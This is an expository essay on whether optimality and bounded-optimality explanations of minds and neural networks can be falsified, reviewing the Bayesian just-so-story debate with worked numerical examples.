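# Can optimality explanations of neural networks be falsified when the network's resources are exactly known?

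## Explaining behaviour as the best possible under limits

A constrained-optimality account explains a system's behaviour as the best possible given a stated goal, environment and set of limits. Ecologists have long explained foraging this way, and since about 1990 psychologists have done the same for memory, categorisation and reasoning, later adding limits on the mind's computing power. Critics object that a modeller who picks the limits after seeing the behaviour can make nearly anything look optimal. With neural networks, however, engineers set the depth, width and numerical precision before training. It is still an open question whether knowing these limits is enough to make an optimality explanation of a network falsifiable.

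### What problem, and why this answer

The vision scientist David Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, describe the levels by the questions a researcher asks. At the computational level, the researcher asks what the system does and why that suits the task. At the algorithmic level, the researcher asks how the system does it, step by step, and at the implementational level, where in the physical machinery the steps happen.

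Marr's own example was a cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shopkeepers require of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Those four requirements determine that the operation is addition, and none of them concerns gears or circuits. Someone who knew only the requirements could predict the total on a register nobody had ever opened, which is why optimality explanations are appealing.

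Most tasks of interest involve uncertainty, and there the usual measure of a suitable answer is probability theory. Zednik and Jäkel give a small example. An experimenter shows white bars on a dark background, half of them from category A and half from category B. Lengths in A follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm, lengths in B one centred on 12 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The participant has to name the category. The *prior* is the probability of each category before the bar appears, here one half. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed length if the bar comes from a given category. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability of category B once the length *x* is known:

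$$p(B \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid B)\,p(B)}{p(x \mid A)\,p(A) + p(x \mid B)\,p(B)}$$

At 11.5 cm the curve for B has height 0.352 and the curve for A has height 0.130, so the probability of B is 0.352 / 0.482, or about 0.73.

To turn a probability into a response, the modeller also needs a *utility*, a number for how good or bad each outcome is. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to answer A below 11 cm and B above it. If A bars become three times as common as B bars, this threshold rises to about 11.55 cm, so the best answer for an 11.5 cm bar is now A. The threshold rises by the same amount if the categories stay equally common but calling an A bar "B" is three times as bad as the opposite mistake. We therefore cannot tell from a participant's threshold alone whether category frequencies or utilities shifted it.

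### From rational analysis to resource-rational analysis

The psychologist John R. Anderson made a research method of this in 1990 and named it rational analysis. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, lists six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system precisely.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Make only minimal assumptions about computational limits.
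4. Derive the optimal behaviour from steps 1 to 3.
5. Check the existing experimental literature against the predictions.
6. If the predictions are off, iterate.

Memory was one of the first applications. Things that have not been needed for a long time are less likely to be needed now. The analysis assumes only one thing about the mind, that memories become available one after another. A good memory system should then retrieve the items most likely to be needed before the others, so long-unused items are slow to retrieve. On this view, forgetting is a result of memory working well. Anderson concedes that such analyses have mostly reconstructed known results, though the method can also yield new predictions.

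Step 3 is the weak point. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, note that exact solutions to the problems people supposedly solve are often intractable, so an analysis that assumes almost no computational limits cannot explain the errors those limits cause.

Computer scientists already had a standard with the machine built in. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separated an agent's architecture from the program running on it, and asked for the best program instead of the best action:

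$$V(l^*, M, E) \ge V(l, M, E) \quad \text{for every program } l \text{ in } L_M$$

Here $l^*$ is the best program, *M* the architecture, $L_M$ the finite set of programs it can run, *E* the set of environments it may face, and *V* the expected utility of what happens when a program runs on *M* in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run does better. One example is tournament chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory. Perfect play is impossible, because a program that searches the game to its end loses on time long before it moves. But eight megabytes is $2^{26}$ bits, about 67 million, so the machine can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters, so the definition makes sense even if nobody knows which one it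 is.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, applied bounded optimality to psychology. They stress that the mind has to run the optimal program but need not find it, since evolution, practice or instruction may have done so. They also stress that utility alone selects the program, so the behaviour under study plays no role in deriving it.

In one of their cases, participants respond aloud to the pitch of a tone and by hand to a visual pattern. They earn more for responding faster and lose points if they give the two responses in the wrong order. Two theories of the mind's architecture differ on whether it can select both responses at once or only one at a time. The modeller derives the best strategy for each architecture under the experiment's real payoffs and compares both with the observed reaction times. The modeller may still fit the duration of each mental process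 to a participant's own data. A quantity that a modeller sets by fitting the behaviour to be explained is a *free parameter*.

Lieder and Griffiths's version is the one most psychologists now cite. For a single decision, the best procedure $h^*$ is

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B}\; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)]$$

The set $H_B$ contains the procedures that brain *B* can execute, and *u* measures how good the resulting judgement or choice is. The cost depends on the running time $t_h$, the mental resources $\rho$ that the procedure uses, and $\lambda$, the value per unit of time that those resources would have had elsewhere. Suppose a person who wants to win at least $5 can choose among seven gambles, and takes the second because all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. This would be careless if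 looking took no time or mental resources, but when it does, taking the first option that is good enough can be the best procedure under the equation, as Caplin and colleagues showed for certain decision problems.

The equation sits inside a method of five steps:

1. Describe an aspect of cognition as a problem with a solution.
2. Posit a class of algorithms the mind might use, the cost of the resources they consume, and the value of a more accurate answer.
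3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best trade-off.
4. Test its predictions against data.
5. Revise the problem or the assumed architecture to deal with significant discrepancies and go round again, or stop if the assumptions are realistic enough.

### The way back from a failed prediction

In Anderson's sixth step and Lieder and Griffiths's fifth, the modeller returns to the assumptions. In the bar example, the ideal policy switches abruptly from A to B at 11 cm, whereas real participants' share of B answers usually climbs smoothly. The modeller might then suppose that the eye measures length with some noise, a common kind of response that Zednik and Jäkel call the added-limitations tweak. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a centimetre, even the best possible observer will call an 11.1 cm bar "B" only about 58 per cent of the time, so the smooth curve is optimal given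 that noise. How much this explains depends on whether the modeller took the half-centimetre figure from a separate experiment on eyesight or chose it to match the curve's slope.

Zednik and Jäkel describe options other than noise. A modeller can suppose that participants are adapted to some environment outside the laboratory, suppose that they hold private priors and private costs, or admit that the behaviour is suboptimal. Lieder and Griffiths also allow for suboptimality, since a modeller may stop with a substantial misfit, provided the constraints rest on a reasonable effort to model the available evidence. In one case they report, Bogacz and colleagues derived how much evidence a person should gather before deciding, in order to earn the most points per second, and people in such experiments gather more. A modeller can record this as a departure from the optimum, or look for a further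 cost that would make the extra caution optimal.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, thinks the second course is often right. Anderson's original method doesn't specify what a modeller should do after revising goals, environment and behaviour without reaching a fit. Once the account includes limits, the misfit becomes a clue to a limit nobody had noticed, much as Newtonian astronomers used the remaining errors in predicted orbits as evidence. That seems right as long as researchers can look for the new limit outside the data that suggested it.

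### Hard limits and costs

Limits take two forms, which affect an argument very differently. A *hard limit* is a bound the system cannot exceed, and a *penalty* counts against using a resource, so the system trades that use against accuracy. Russell and Subramanian prove a small theorem about each. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty *c* per second, the best program is the procedure with the highest value of quality minus *c* times running time.

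For example, a quick procedure might earn a reward of 0.5 in two seconds and a slow one 0.8 in seven. Under a five-second deadline, the quick one is optimal, and a machine that runs the slow one is not bounded-optimal. If instead each second reduces the reward by *c*, the quick one is better when *c* is above 0.06 and the slow one when *c* is below it. An observer who does not know *c* can therefore call either choice optimal.

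The distinction between hard limits and penalties does not perfectly match the distinction between what is known and what is guessed. Human working memory may have a hard limit whose size psychologists dispute, while an engineer can add a penalty on large weights to a network's training objective and state its exact size. A guess is still easier to hide in a penalty than in a limit, because a penalty need not correspond to any part that someone could count.

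### The transformer and in-context learning

The transformer is the neural-network design behind most large language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head scores how well that position matches itself and each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. The second, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.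 Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so results accumulate from layer to layer. The context window is the largest number of tokens the network can take in at once. The number format fixes how many bits store each number, and 16 bits allow at most 65,536 distinct values.

The network uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The goal of training is to lower the *next-token loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly shifts the network's weights (the numbers in its matrices) in the direction that reduces the average loss.

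Bounded optimality applies to a transformer with almost no change. The architecture *M* is a transformer of given depth, width, context window and number format, a program is one setting of the weights, and *V* is the negative of the average loss. A transformer with about four million 16-bit weights takes up eight megabytes, the same as in the chess computer example. Some setting of those weights has the lowest loss, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

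A transformer often does better at a task when its input includes a few examples, even though its weights no longer change in ordinary use. This is called *in-context learning*. Researchers often study it with linear regression, where they can calculate the best answer. For each input, the experimenter draws a hidden coefficient *w* at random and presents example pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is *w* times *x* plus noise. The network must then predict *y* for a new *x*. In experiments, *x* is usually a list of several numbers, with a coefficient for each. Because *w* changes with each input, the network cannot succeed by storing a single value during training.

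Suppose *w* comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the new *x* is 3. Least squares chooses the line through the origin that fits the examples most closely. The products of *x* and *y* sum to 8 and the squares of *x* sum to 5, so the line's slope is 8/5 and it predicts 4.8. A Bayesian reasoner who knows the distribution of *w* adds the ratio of noise variance to prior variance, here 1, to the denominator. This reduces the slope to 8/6 and the prediction to 4.0. That prediction has the lowest expected squared error of any answer.

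### What would count against an account

An account that commits to 4.0 is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory. Popper (1957), in *Science*, contrasts Einstein's theory of gravitation, which would have failed if the 1919 eclipse photographs had shown no shift in the stars near the sun, with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could attribute both one man's drowning of a child and another man's dying to save one to feelings of inferiority. For Popper, a good theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out the better. Its defenders can always rescue it from a bad result with an *ad hoc* assumption, one made only for that purpose, but this lowers its scientific status because the theory escapes the test without facing a new one. Other repairs do lead to a new test. The Internet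 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells Popper's example of Uranus, whose orbit did not match Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. They found the planet, Neptune, in 1846.

If a trained network answers 4.4 to the regression problem, the Bayesian account fails unless the modeller supposes that training left the network with a prior variance of 2.2 instead of 1, which makes 4.4 exactly optimal. This repair can be tested, as the proposal of Neptune was, if the modeller then keeps 2.2 fixed and predicts the network's answers to a thousand new inputs. But a modeller who picks a new variance for each input that doesn't fit can accommodate any answer between 0 and 4.8 on this problem, and any answer at all if the mean of the prior is also free.

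## The just-so-story objection and the replies to it

Biologists argued about this kind of freedom well before psychologists did. A *just-so story* is an explanation that someone has fitted to known facts and would have fitted equally well to the opposite facts. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how the camel got his hump and the leopard his spots. The complaint goes back to *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), which attacked the way evolutionary biologists explained the traits of organisms. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that form between arches whenever a builder sets a dome on top, though they can look made for the mosaics that fill them.

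Gould and Lewontin objected to splitting an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. When a trait fell short of the best design, the only explanation these stories allowed was a trade-off with a competing demand, so the trait still counted as a product of adaptation. Suppose a bird's wings are shorter than the best length for fast flight. A biologist can say that short wings help it turn among trees. If the wings had been longer, the same biologist could have said that speed mattered more. Neither story can be tested until someone finds out how much turning and speed each benefit the bird.

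### The argument against Bayesian psychology

In 2012, Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, brought the same charge against psychologists who explain behaviour as Bayesian inference. They had no quarrel with Bayes' rule as mathematics. Their targets were statements such as one from 2006 that in core domains "human cognition approaches an optimal level of performance". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

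1. Bayes' rule does not say which priors, likelihoods, utilities or rival hypotheses to use, so the modeller has to choose them.
2. In many published models, the modellers made these choices after seeing the behaviour, in order to match it.
3. If people had behaved differently, the modellers would have made other choices and called that behaviour optimal too.
4. So the claim that people are near-optimal was never at risk, and a good fit is little evidence for it.

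Nobody disputes that modellers have choices to make. A reader can check each model's history to see whether the modellers made those choices after seeing the data. It is much harder to establish what they would have chosen if the data had been different, and the conclusion depends on that.

### Perception, reading and penalty kicks

Objects seem to move more slowly when they stand out less from the background, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. According to Bowers and Davis, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion in 2002 by assuming that low contrast makes the eye's evidence about speed less reliable and that people have a prior that favours slow movement. The less reliable the evidence is, the more the prior affects the estimate. For example, if the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second, and the eye's error has a standard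 deviation of 2, the best estimate for an object moving at 10 is on average 9.6. If fog raises the error to 5, the average estimate falls to 8.0.

Weiss and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence for the slow prior. To match the data in detail, they also added a function that converted on-screen contrast into perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis found no justification for it except a better fit. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett reported in 2006 that the illusion often reverses at high speeds, so that low contrast makes things look faster. A prior centred on zero cannot produce this reversal. Critics can usually only guess what a modeller would have done with the opposite result, but Stocker and Simoncelli wrote in the same year that if their own data were to show such an increase, their model could fit it with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

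A prior that favors slow speeds is plausible, and researchers could test it by recording how fast things move across people's field of view. Bowers and Davis doubt that a single slow prior would be optimal even if the recordings supported it, because an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind move at different speeds, and an ideal observer might use a different prior for each.

The second case is the Bayesian Reader, a model of word recognition that the psychologist Dennis Norris published in 2006. The model sets a word's prior to its frequency in the language, so it recognises common words more quickly, as people do. But the age at which people learned a word also affects how quickly they recognise it. Norris answered that this age could influence the prior as well. Showing "table" for 50 milliseconds helps people recognise TABLE immediately afterwards, and Norris and Kinoshita later explained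 this with the prior too, as a temporary rise for that word.

The likelihood depends on how the model codes the letters of a word, and that coding changed too. The original scheme, borrowed from a 1981 model, could not explain why a glimpse of "talbe" helps people recognise TABLE. Norris and Kinoshita adopted a different scheme in 2007. By 2010 Norris and colleagues favoured a third, which could also find CAT inside TREECAT, but they had not built it into the model. Bowers and Davis accept that modellers should replace assumptions that don't work, but they object to Norris's statement that the model had "not been influenced or changed in any way by consideration of the data". Norris wrote this in 2006, before the coding changed, so at best it is true of the first version.

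In the third case, the modellers changed the utility function. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie found that goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet nearly all of them jump early. Kickers score most often when they aim for the upper corners, yet they mostly shoot low. The proposed explanation is that both are optimising something other than goals, because a keeper feels worse about conceding while standing still than in mid-dive, and a kicker takes all the blame for missing the net, whereas a save is partly credited to the keeper.

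Some invented numbers show how much freedom this gives. Suppose a keeper who waits concedes 70 per cent of penalties and one who jumps early concedes 85 per cent. Let a goal conceded after a dive cost 1 unit of misery, and a goal conceded after waiting cost 1 + *r*. Jumping early is then the better policy whenever

$$0.85 < 0.70\,(1 + r)$$

which is true for any *r* above about 0.21. For any smaller *r*, the keeper should wait. Bowers and Davis think the explanation reasonable, and so it is. But if keepers had waited, a modeller could have called them optimal savers of goals. Only a separate measurement of *r*, perhaps by asking keepers to rate recordings of their own failures, would put the explanation at risk.

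Their example from reasoning is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". The logical answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 2 would break the rule. People often turn over the 2 and rarely the 7. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater argued that this is close to optimal if the participants are asking whether A and 2 tend to go together. Turning over A and 2 then gives the most information, provided that As and 2s are both rare.

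But when Schroyens and Schaeken pooled 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from such a rule, the model fitted only if both were fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that the experimenter asserts the rule in those experiments, whereas it is a conjecture in Wason's puzzle, and that people sensibly make different assumptions in each case. They may be right, but Bayes' rule did not predict the difference, and they added the extra assumption after the data were in.

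### Choosing the task and the decision rule

Modellers also choose which tasks to study. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum asked people whether a tower of blocks would fall, and the answers closely matched a model that combined Newton's laws with some error in seeing where the blocks are. A balance beam involves the same physics of weight and distance, and this kind of model gets it right every time with any reasonable amount of visual error. Children and many adults make mistakes because they often count the weights on each side and ignore how far each one sits from the pivot. A researcher who tested only towers would conclude that people have near-optimal intuitive physics.

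There is a similar freedom in the decision rule, which turns probabilities into responses. Frank and Goodman published an experiment in 2012 in which people bet $100 on which of three objects a speaker meant by a word. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". Frank and Goodman assumed that listeners expect speakers to choose a word with a probability proportional to how specific it is. To pick out the blue circle, a speaker would say "circle", which fits one object, twice as often as "blue", which fits two. To pick out the blue square, a speaker would use "blue" and "square" equally often. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability that "blue" means the square is

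$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

so a listener who bets in proportion would put $60 on the square and $40 on the circle.

The standard rule in decision theory, however, is to take the best option every time. A speaker who followed it would never call the circle "blue", so the listener should bet the whole $100 on the square. People's bets matched the proportional rule almost perfectly and the standard rule badly. Both versions use Bayes' rule, but the one that fits assumes a less optimal speaker.

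### Models, frameworks and the freedom of rivals

Thomas Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, including Norris, replied in the same issue of the journal with *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. Griffiths later co-authored work on resource-rational analysis.

They answer the charge that nothing could count against the optimality claim by distinguishing models from frameworks, citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A model accounts for a specific phenomenon with specific assumptions. The slow prior together with a stated amount of visual error is a model, and an experiment can refute it, unless its defenders rescue it with *ad hoc* changes, as defenders of any theory can. A framework is a general perspective with tools for building models. Scientists keep it as long as its models yield new predictions that experiments confirm, and lose interest when the models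 need constant patching. On this view, nobody can directly falsify Bayesian psychology, but the same is true of quantum mechanics and the germ theory of disease.

This defence works only if nobody uses the framework to assert that people are optimal. Griffiths and colleagues accept this, writing that they would worry about falsifiability if they took the framework as an unconditional claim that people are optimal. They add that modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. In their view, comparing people with an optimal solution is a way to generate hypotheses about why people behave as they do, and does not imply that anyone computes the solution.

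In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis find this hard to reconcile with the literature. The paper on slow motion, for instance, is titled "Motion illusions as optimal percepts". The Bayesian Reader's priors and letter codes changed between versions, but every version kept the claim that word recognition is near-optimal. The rejoinder seems correct about papers like these. A researcher who will give up each specific assumption but never the general claim is treating the general claim as the finding, so that claim needs its own evidence.

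The dispute was partly over what each side believed. In 2011 Jones and Love criticised "Bayesian fundamentalism", the attempt to explain the mind from its environment and tasks while ignoring its mechanisms. Chater and colleagues replied that such fundamentalism existed only in Jones and Love's imagination. A year later Bowers and Davis received much the same reply about "theoretical Bayesians", their name for people who think the mind's own algorithms are Bayesian.

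Griffiths and colleagues argue that "optimal" means nothing until someone specifies the problem, including what the person assumes about the world. A Bayesian model is therefore a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. If their behaviour matches a model with a prior that favours slow motion, researchers learn that people expect slow motion. The rejoinder is that a different prior, paired with a different likelihood, would quite likely fit just as well. The shifted threshold in the bar example was ambiguous in the same way. Researchers who assume optimality to discover people's priors need a way to tell the candidate priors apart, and the fit alone may not provide it.

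The reply to the objection about the modeller's freedom to choose is that every modeller has it. Someone who models the mind with a neural network picks the architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the training data. Someone who models it with symbolic rules can write as many rules as they like. Bayesian assumptions look more arbitrary only because the modeller has to state them openly. Griffiths and colleagues give an example from word recognition. The time people need to recognise a word falls with the logarithm of its frequency. Several non-Bayesian models, one of them by Colin Davis himself, include a logarithm to fit the data, whereas in the Bayesian Reader the logarithmic relation follows from using word frequencies as priors.

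That is a good example of a model getting from its principles something that its rivals had to put in by hand. But the comparison with rivals is weaker as a general defence. Bowers and Davis reply that they never said Bayesian models had more free parameters than others. They stressed the models' flexibility because Bayesians had advertised the lack of it. Norris and McQueen, for instance, had credited the disappearance of parameters to the assumption that listeners are close to optimal. A rival's flexibility also does not make an optimality claim easier to falsify. A network modeller who fits twenty parameters to reading times has a loose theory of reading, but usually does not conclude that people read as well as possible.

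Bowers and Davis also argue that Bayesian models can be proved wrong in fewer ways, because most of them describe only what the mind computes. Some proponents of these models acknowledge that they do not predict how long a response will take or how a brain injury will affect it. Psychologists who build step-by-step models of mental processes treat these facts as critical tests.

### Priors that someone measured

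The claim that modellers set their assumptions after the fact is the easiest to check, and in some cases it is false. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a man will live, given that he is now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They took the prior from life-span statistics, assumed that the questioner was equally likely to meet the man at any point in his life, and applied Bayes' rule. They predicted that people would answer with the median of the resulting distribution. Across eight kinds of quantity, people's answers were often close to the prediction. Griffiths and colleagues cite this as one of the rare studies that argue for optimality, and say that such studies commonly constrain their assumptions.

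Measuring the prior still leaves other assumptions to choose. One of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's questions was how long a poem is, given that a friend's favourite line is, say, line 12. They measured the lengths of poems in an online collection, but they assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. In another online collection, readers' favourites are mostly first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common. Line 12 is not a first line, so the best guess is that the poem ends there, and people who expect many more lines are not giving the optimal answer. Both analyses took the prior from data, but the verdict on optimality changed because the first relied on an unchecked assumption about favourite lines.

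Bowers and Davis also object that simpler procedures could explain this study's results. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei matched the results just as well with a crude procedure that bases each answer on two remembered cases. Later experiments by Lewandowsky and colleagues favoured the Bayesian model over this procedure, but Bowers and Davis suggest others. For example, a student might know that people live to about 75, give that answer for anyone younger, and add a few years for anyone older. This objection concerns how people arrive at their answers. It doesn't count against the claim that the answers are near-optimal, since a crude procedure can give excellent answers.

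Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, defends Bayesian models by examining what individual models assume. In a study Hahn did with Harris, participants played the police and judged where a body lay from the reports of several unreliable witnesses. The task specified the prior probabilities, so the modellers had nothing to choose or fit. In the 1960s, psychologists similarly drew coloured poker chips from bags of known composition and asked people how their beliefs had changed. These cases show that Bayesian models are not inherently flexible. But experimenters designed these tasks around stated probabilities, and few tasks outside a laboratory are like that.

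Even a free parameter need not protect a model from failure. Anderson's rational account of categorisation describes how people sort unlabelled objects into groups, and its prior contains a number *c* that sets how readily they start a new group. After *n* objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new group is

$$p(\text{new}) = \frac{1 - c}{(1 - c) + cn}$$

With ten objects sorted, this is about 0.01 if *c* is 0.9 and about 0.19 if *c* is 0.3. Hahn calls such a model flexible and distinguishes it from a vague one, whose predictions nobody can determine. Researchers can run the model for many values of *c* and compare the results with human behaviour and with rival models. Pothos and colleagues made this comparison and found that some of the rivals performed better.

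So a model with a free parameter can still fail to fit the data. But Anderson's equation specifies in advance where *c* enters and what it can do, whereas the goalkeeper's embarrassment was added to the utility function only when it was needed to explain the behaviour. If a modeller can add new terms at will, the model has no fixed range of predictions. In Hahn's summary, Jones and Love complained that rational models were unconstrained because modellers rarely measured the environment or looked at data on mental processes, and the implied remedy is to do both.

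### From free priors to free limits

None of these models relies much on limits to computation, but the objection easily extends to models that do. Bowers and Davis had already noticed that the claim of Bayesian optimality concerns only the stage that interprets the evidence. Earlier stages can be badly designed without contradicting the claim, with light receptors at the back of the retina and neurons that respond differently to the same image on different occasions. A modeller can therefore blame a misfit on noisy evidence. Resource-rational analysis gives the modeller more ways to explain a misfit, because the interpreting stage may now be slow, have poor memory or need a lot of resources to run.

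More than twenty commentaries appeared with Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article, and several address this problem. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) object in *The importance of constraints on constraints* that the method does not restrict what counts as a constraint. The scarce resource is time in models of decision-making, storage in models of memory, the number of variables a person can consider in models of reasoning, and the effort of communicating in models of language. They expect overfitting and just-so stories if modelers can choose a new limit for each new domain.

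Their remedy is to allow only one kind of limit in every model, a cap on how much information can pass through a channel. In visual memory, the cap limits how well a person could reconstruct an image from memory. With a high capacity they would recall fine detail, and with a low one only the gist, such as that a boy was eating an apple. Engineers already have a theory of the best possible performance at each capacity, so a modeller would only have to estimate the capacity and could not invent a new kind of limit when the old one failed.

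Lieder and Griffiths (2020) reject the remedy in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, their response to the commentaries. They point out that some limits concern how much a mind can compute with the information it has, and that a shortage of time differs from a small working memory. They also deny that researchers can assume whatever constraints they like, because under their method assumed constraints "should be empirically grounded or empirically tested".

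A modeller can meet that demand by grounding a limit in evidence or by testing it. Grounding it, say by measuring working memory in a separate task, fixes the limit before the behaviour can influence it. Testing is weaker unless it uses fresh data, because a limit chosen to match some behaviour will match that behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths also concede to other commentators that modellers still lack a principled way to identify limits, and that poor performance may come from a limit, a bad strategy, or both.

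One commentator, Cvetomir Dimov, suggests getting round this by assuming that people use the best procedure available to them. We can then ask under which limits the observed procedure would be the best, and so narrow down what the limits are. Lieder and Griffiths agree. This is a sensible way to find candidate limits, but the behaviour used to infer the limits cannot then be used with them as evidence of optimality. In the earlier example of a quick and a slow procedure, if we assume that someone who picks the quick one chooses optimally, we learn that they value a second of their time at 0.06 or more. We cannot then cite the same choice, together with that value, as evidence that they choose optimally.

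Dobromir Rahnev, another commentator, makes the same distinction. People tend to give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states. Their minds may distort the probabilities and then use them optimally, or represent them fairly well and use them poorly, and a model with an adjustable distortion will fit either way. Rahnev therefore holds that claims about human rationality need prespecified models with no free parameters, with each person's distortion settled beforehand. A prediction from such a model is a *zero-parameter prediction*, derived entirely from quantities measured or stipulated before anyone looks at the behaviour. Rahnev adds that very few papers contain any. If a misfit suggests a new limit, researchers should test it on independent data, preferably under new conditions.

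The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus go further and attack the presumption that some limit will always be found. They say that bounded optimality is empty if taken to the extreme, since a brain's architecture constrains whatever it does. A more serious version looks false to them. They point out that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and that people who learn memory tricks, such as placing items along an imagined route, remember far more than people ordinarily do, so ordinary recall cannot be at the limit of what neurons allow. Davis and Marcus also accuse Lieder and Griffiths of listing cases that suit the theory without asking how many do not.

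Lieder and Griffiths answer the last point by saying that they meant to survey a method and had included analyses in which people fell short. They grant that researchers may mostly publish analyses of behaviour that is roughly resource-rational and leave the failures unpublished, though they have seen no evidence of this. On the parachutists, they reply that a mechanism can be the best on average over a lifetime and still fail on particular occasions, so isolated errors don't refute the claim that it is optimal. They are right, so a critic needs to show errors that are frequent and serious under the conditions for which the mechanism is supposed to be optimal.

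Their answer about memory is less convincing. They agree that limits on neurons alone do not explain such failures, and suggest that human memory may be optimal for the environments in which it evolved, where finding one's way and dealing with other people mattered more than remembering ten-digit numbers. They may well be right, but this leaves theorists free to adjust their assumptions about the environment instead of the limits, and few people have measured what our ancestors needed to remember or how often.

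Lieder and Griffiths treat a weight illusion in a similar way. One heavy box can feel heavier than a stack of three boxes that includes it, which a group of commentators led by Eric Mandelbaum had described as the opposite of Bayesian. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people estimate volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards a typical value, and multiply the two.

Suppose the heavy box weighs 240 grams and the other two weigh 30 grams each, so the stack weighs 300 grams, or 100 grams per box. Someone who moves each estimate of volume halfway towards two boxes, but leaves the density estimates unchanged, will judge the single box to weigh 1.5 × 240 = 360 grams and the stack 2.5 × 100 = 250 grams, which produces the illusion. If the same person also moves each density halfway towards the midpoint of 170, the judgements become about 308 and 338 grams, and the illusion disappears.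 The proposal therefore explains the illusion only when the prior on volume shifts estimates more strongly than the prior on density. A separate experiment on how people judge volume and density could show whether it does.

Lieder and Griffiths's most general answer is that they never set out to prove people rational. They agree with Rahnev that bounded optimality is a tool for searching the endless possible mechanisms of the mind, and that even a long run of successes would show only that the tool is useful, not that the assumption is true. This answers the objection, but anyone who takes this position can no longer explain a behaviour by saying that it is the best the mind can do. They can still use optimality to find hypotheses about mental processes.

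### The condition that both sides accept

Bowers and Davis say that researchers who want to claim near-optimal behaviour should build the model from the problem, the environment and independent facts about biology and processing limits such as short-term memory, and should set the priors and likelihoods without regard to the data. Griffiths and colleagues agree that an argument for optimality "requires strong constraints on the assumptions that go into such models". The two sides disagree about how often modellers have met this condition, and about how much it matters when optimality is used only to suggest hypotheses. Nobody in either exchange defends the inference the critics attacked, that a mind is optimal because a model fits its behaviour well under assumptions chosen to produce that fit.

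That condition is hard to meet for limits on the human mind. Dimov's reason, which goes back to Allen Newell, one of the founders of cognitive science, is that every psychological experiment measures the combined result of several mental processes. A response that takes 600 milliseconds includes the time to see the stimulus, recall what it means, decide and press a key. A researcher can work out how long the decision took only by making assumptions about the other three steps.

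## How much an optimality claim rules out

A modeller who can choose any prior can always fit a single answer. Fitting several answers with the same prior is harder.

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. Someone who has seen three heads in four tosses must state the probability of heads on the next toss. A common family of priors for this problem has two parameters, *a* and *b*. A reasoner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior behaves as if they had counted *a* heads and *b* tails before the first toss, so after *h* heads in *n* tosses they predict

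$$p(\text{heads}) = \frac{a + h}{a + b + n}$$

| Prior | Prediction before any toss | Prediction after 3 heads in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 15) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Beta(15, 1) | 0.94 | 0.90 |

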